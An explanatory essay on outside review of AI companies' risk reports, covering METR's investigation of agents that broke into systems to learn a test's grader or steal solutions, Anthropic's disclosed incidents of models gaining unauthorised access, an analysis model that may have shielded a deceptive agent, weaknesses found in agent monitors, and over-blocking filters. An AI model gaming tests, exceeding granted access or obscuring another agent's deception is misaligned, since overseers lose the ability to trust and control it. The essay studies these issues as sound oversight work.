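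The records were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They say they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers state that these restrictions kept out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report notes. Reviewers who take no fee can still have a reason to soften a report. These reviewers admit they knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about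 drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

The investigation changed the account of the agents' goals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that in a sample of 100 agents, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, and about 30 were looking for solutions or other agents' records. An AI classified the agents, and the reviewers had no time to check the classifications carefully, so this is moderate evidence at best.

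One commenter on the copy of the report posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, and wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

Preparing records for an outside review can expose mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting records for METR in August found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. This wider search was good practice and its result was reassuring, but Anthropic might never have done it if nobody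 had asked for the records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had not presented a plan by mid-October.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner in embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

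A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need, and defined it as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A firm that Anthropic pays doesn't obviously meet that standard. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in clients thinking AI is safe.

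Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally protected documents and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

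Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is probably that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR's *Updates* lists no assessment by the embedded team up to 5 November, so it is too early to say whether the team will change any conclusions.

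### Rewards for finding faults

Red teams may seem to have wasted their time if they find nothing, so they have a reason to find something and make it sound serious. METR's staff have tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They spent three weeks on each, joined by a Redwood researcher at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times. The findings are useful to the engineers who have to fix the weaknesses, but a skilled person with three weeks would probably find some in nearly any complicated system.

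Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed against one model and 5% against another. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3% for the first model and practically 100% for the second. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the headline "Red team breaks model" about which model was tested. They could distinguish the two by the number of successes, which should be about 5 for the first and 50 for the second.

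Reassuring headlines can be just as uninformative. If a company's red team makes only ten attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding nothing against the stronger model and a 60% chance against the weaker one. The headline "Red team finds nothing" is then only about 1.6 times as likely for the stronger model as for the weaker one. Red teams should report how often they tried as well as how often they succeeded, whichever result they or their employers would prefer.

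METR's record doesn't suggest a strong bias towards alarm. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, it agreed that the risk in question was low or very low. It received funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly for investigating AI incidents, and its donors might lose interest if AI turned out to be harmless. But it also needs the companies' goodwill to get access, which creates pressure to play down risk. Nobody knows whether these two pressures are equally strong, so they may not cancel out.

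Red teams and independent reviewers rarely examine claims about benefits the way they examine claims about risks. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on weapons, but neither reviewed the benefits. A red team for benefits would ask who measured each one, what people would have used instead, and whether another company would have provided it anyway. Such a team would probably have caught the United Nations panel's mistake about materials discovery.

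Red teams should also test for excessive caution. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. This may be justified if the danger is a biological weapon, but somebody should have to make that argument and check whether a better filter would block fewer harmless requests. The people blocked may include safety researchers. Wijk and colleagues encountered OpenAI's cybersecurity filters during their investigation and could work properly only after the company switched the filters off.

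### More than a formality

A favourable review is good evidence that an assessment is sound only if the reviewer would probably have objected to an unsound one. QinetiQ signed off the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without reading the reports, so it was about as likely to approve an unsound case as a sound one. Even when a reviewer reads everything, approval is weak evidence if the reviewer approves 95% of sound assessments and 90% of unsound ones.

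To reject unsound assessments, reviewers need to see the evidence behind the report, choose some of the questions themselves, and have enough time to notice gaps in the first batch of evidence, as the team at OpenAI did on its second visit. They should also include someone who doubts the conclusion, which means a worried reviewer if the assessment is that a model is safe, or a sceptic if it is that the model is dangerous.

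Reviewers' findings then have to reach people outside the company. The most important protections are the right to publish without a company veto and the right to say when a redaction removed something that mattered. Reviewers also have a reason to soften their criticism if the company can replace them or end their access after a critical report, even when someone else pays them. A regulator or shared fund that assigned reviewers to companies would weaken that reason, though it would also need safeguards against appointing only people who share its views.

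Finally, the review has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. METR's review of the February report appeared in May, after the public had been using the model for months, and its November review covered models from July. Reviews this late can improve the next assessment but can't delay a release. A company that wanted a review to affect the release could ask for it beforehand and state in advance what it would do if the reviewers disagreed, including which restrictions it would drop if they found the danger smaller than it had thought.
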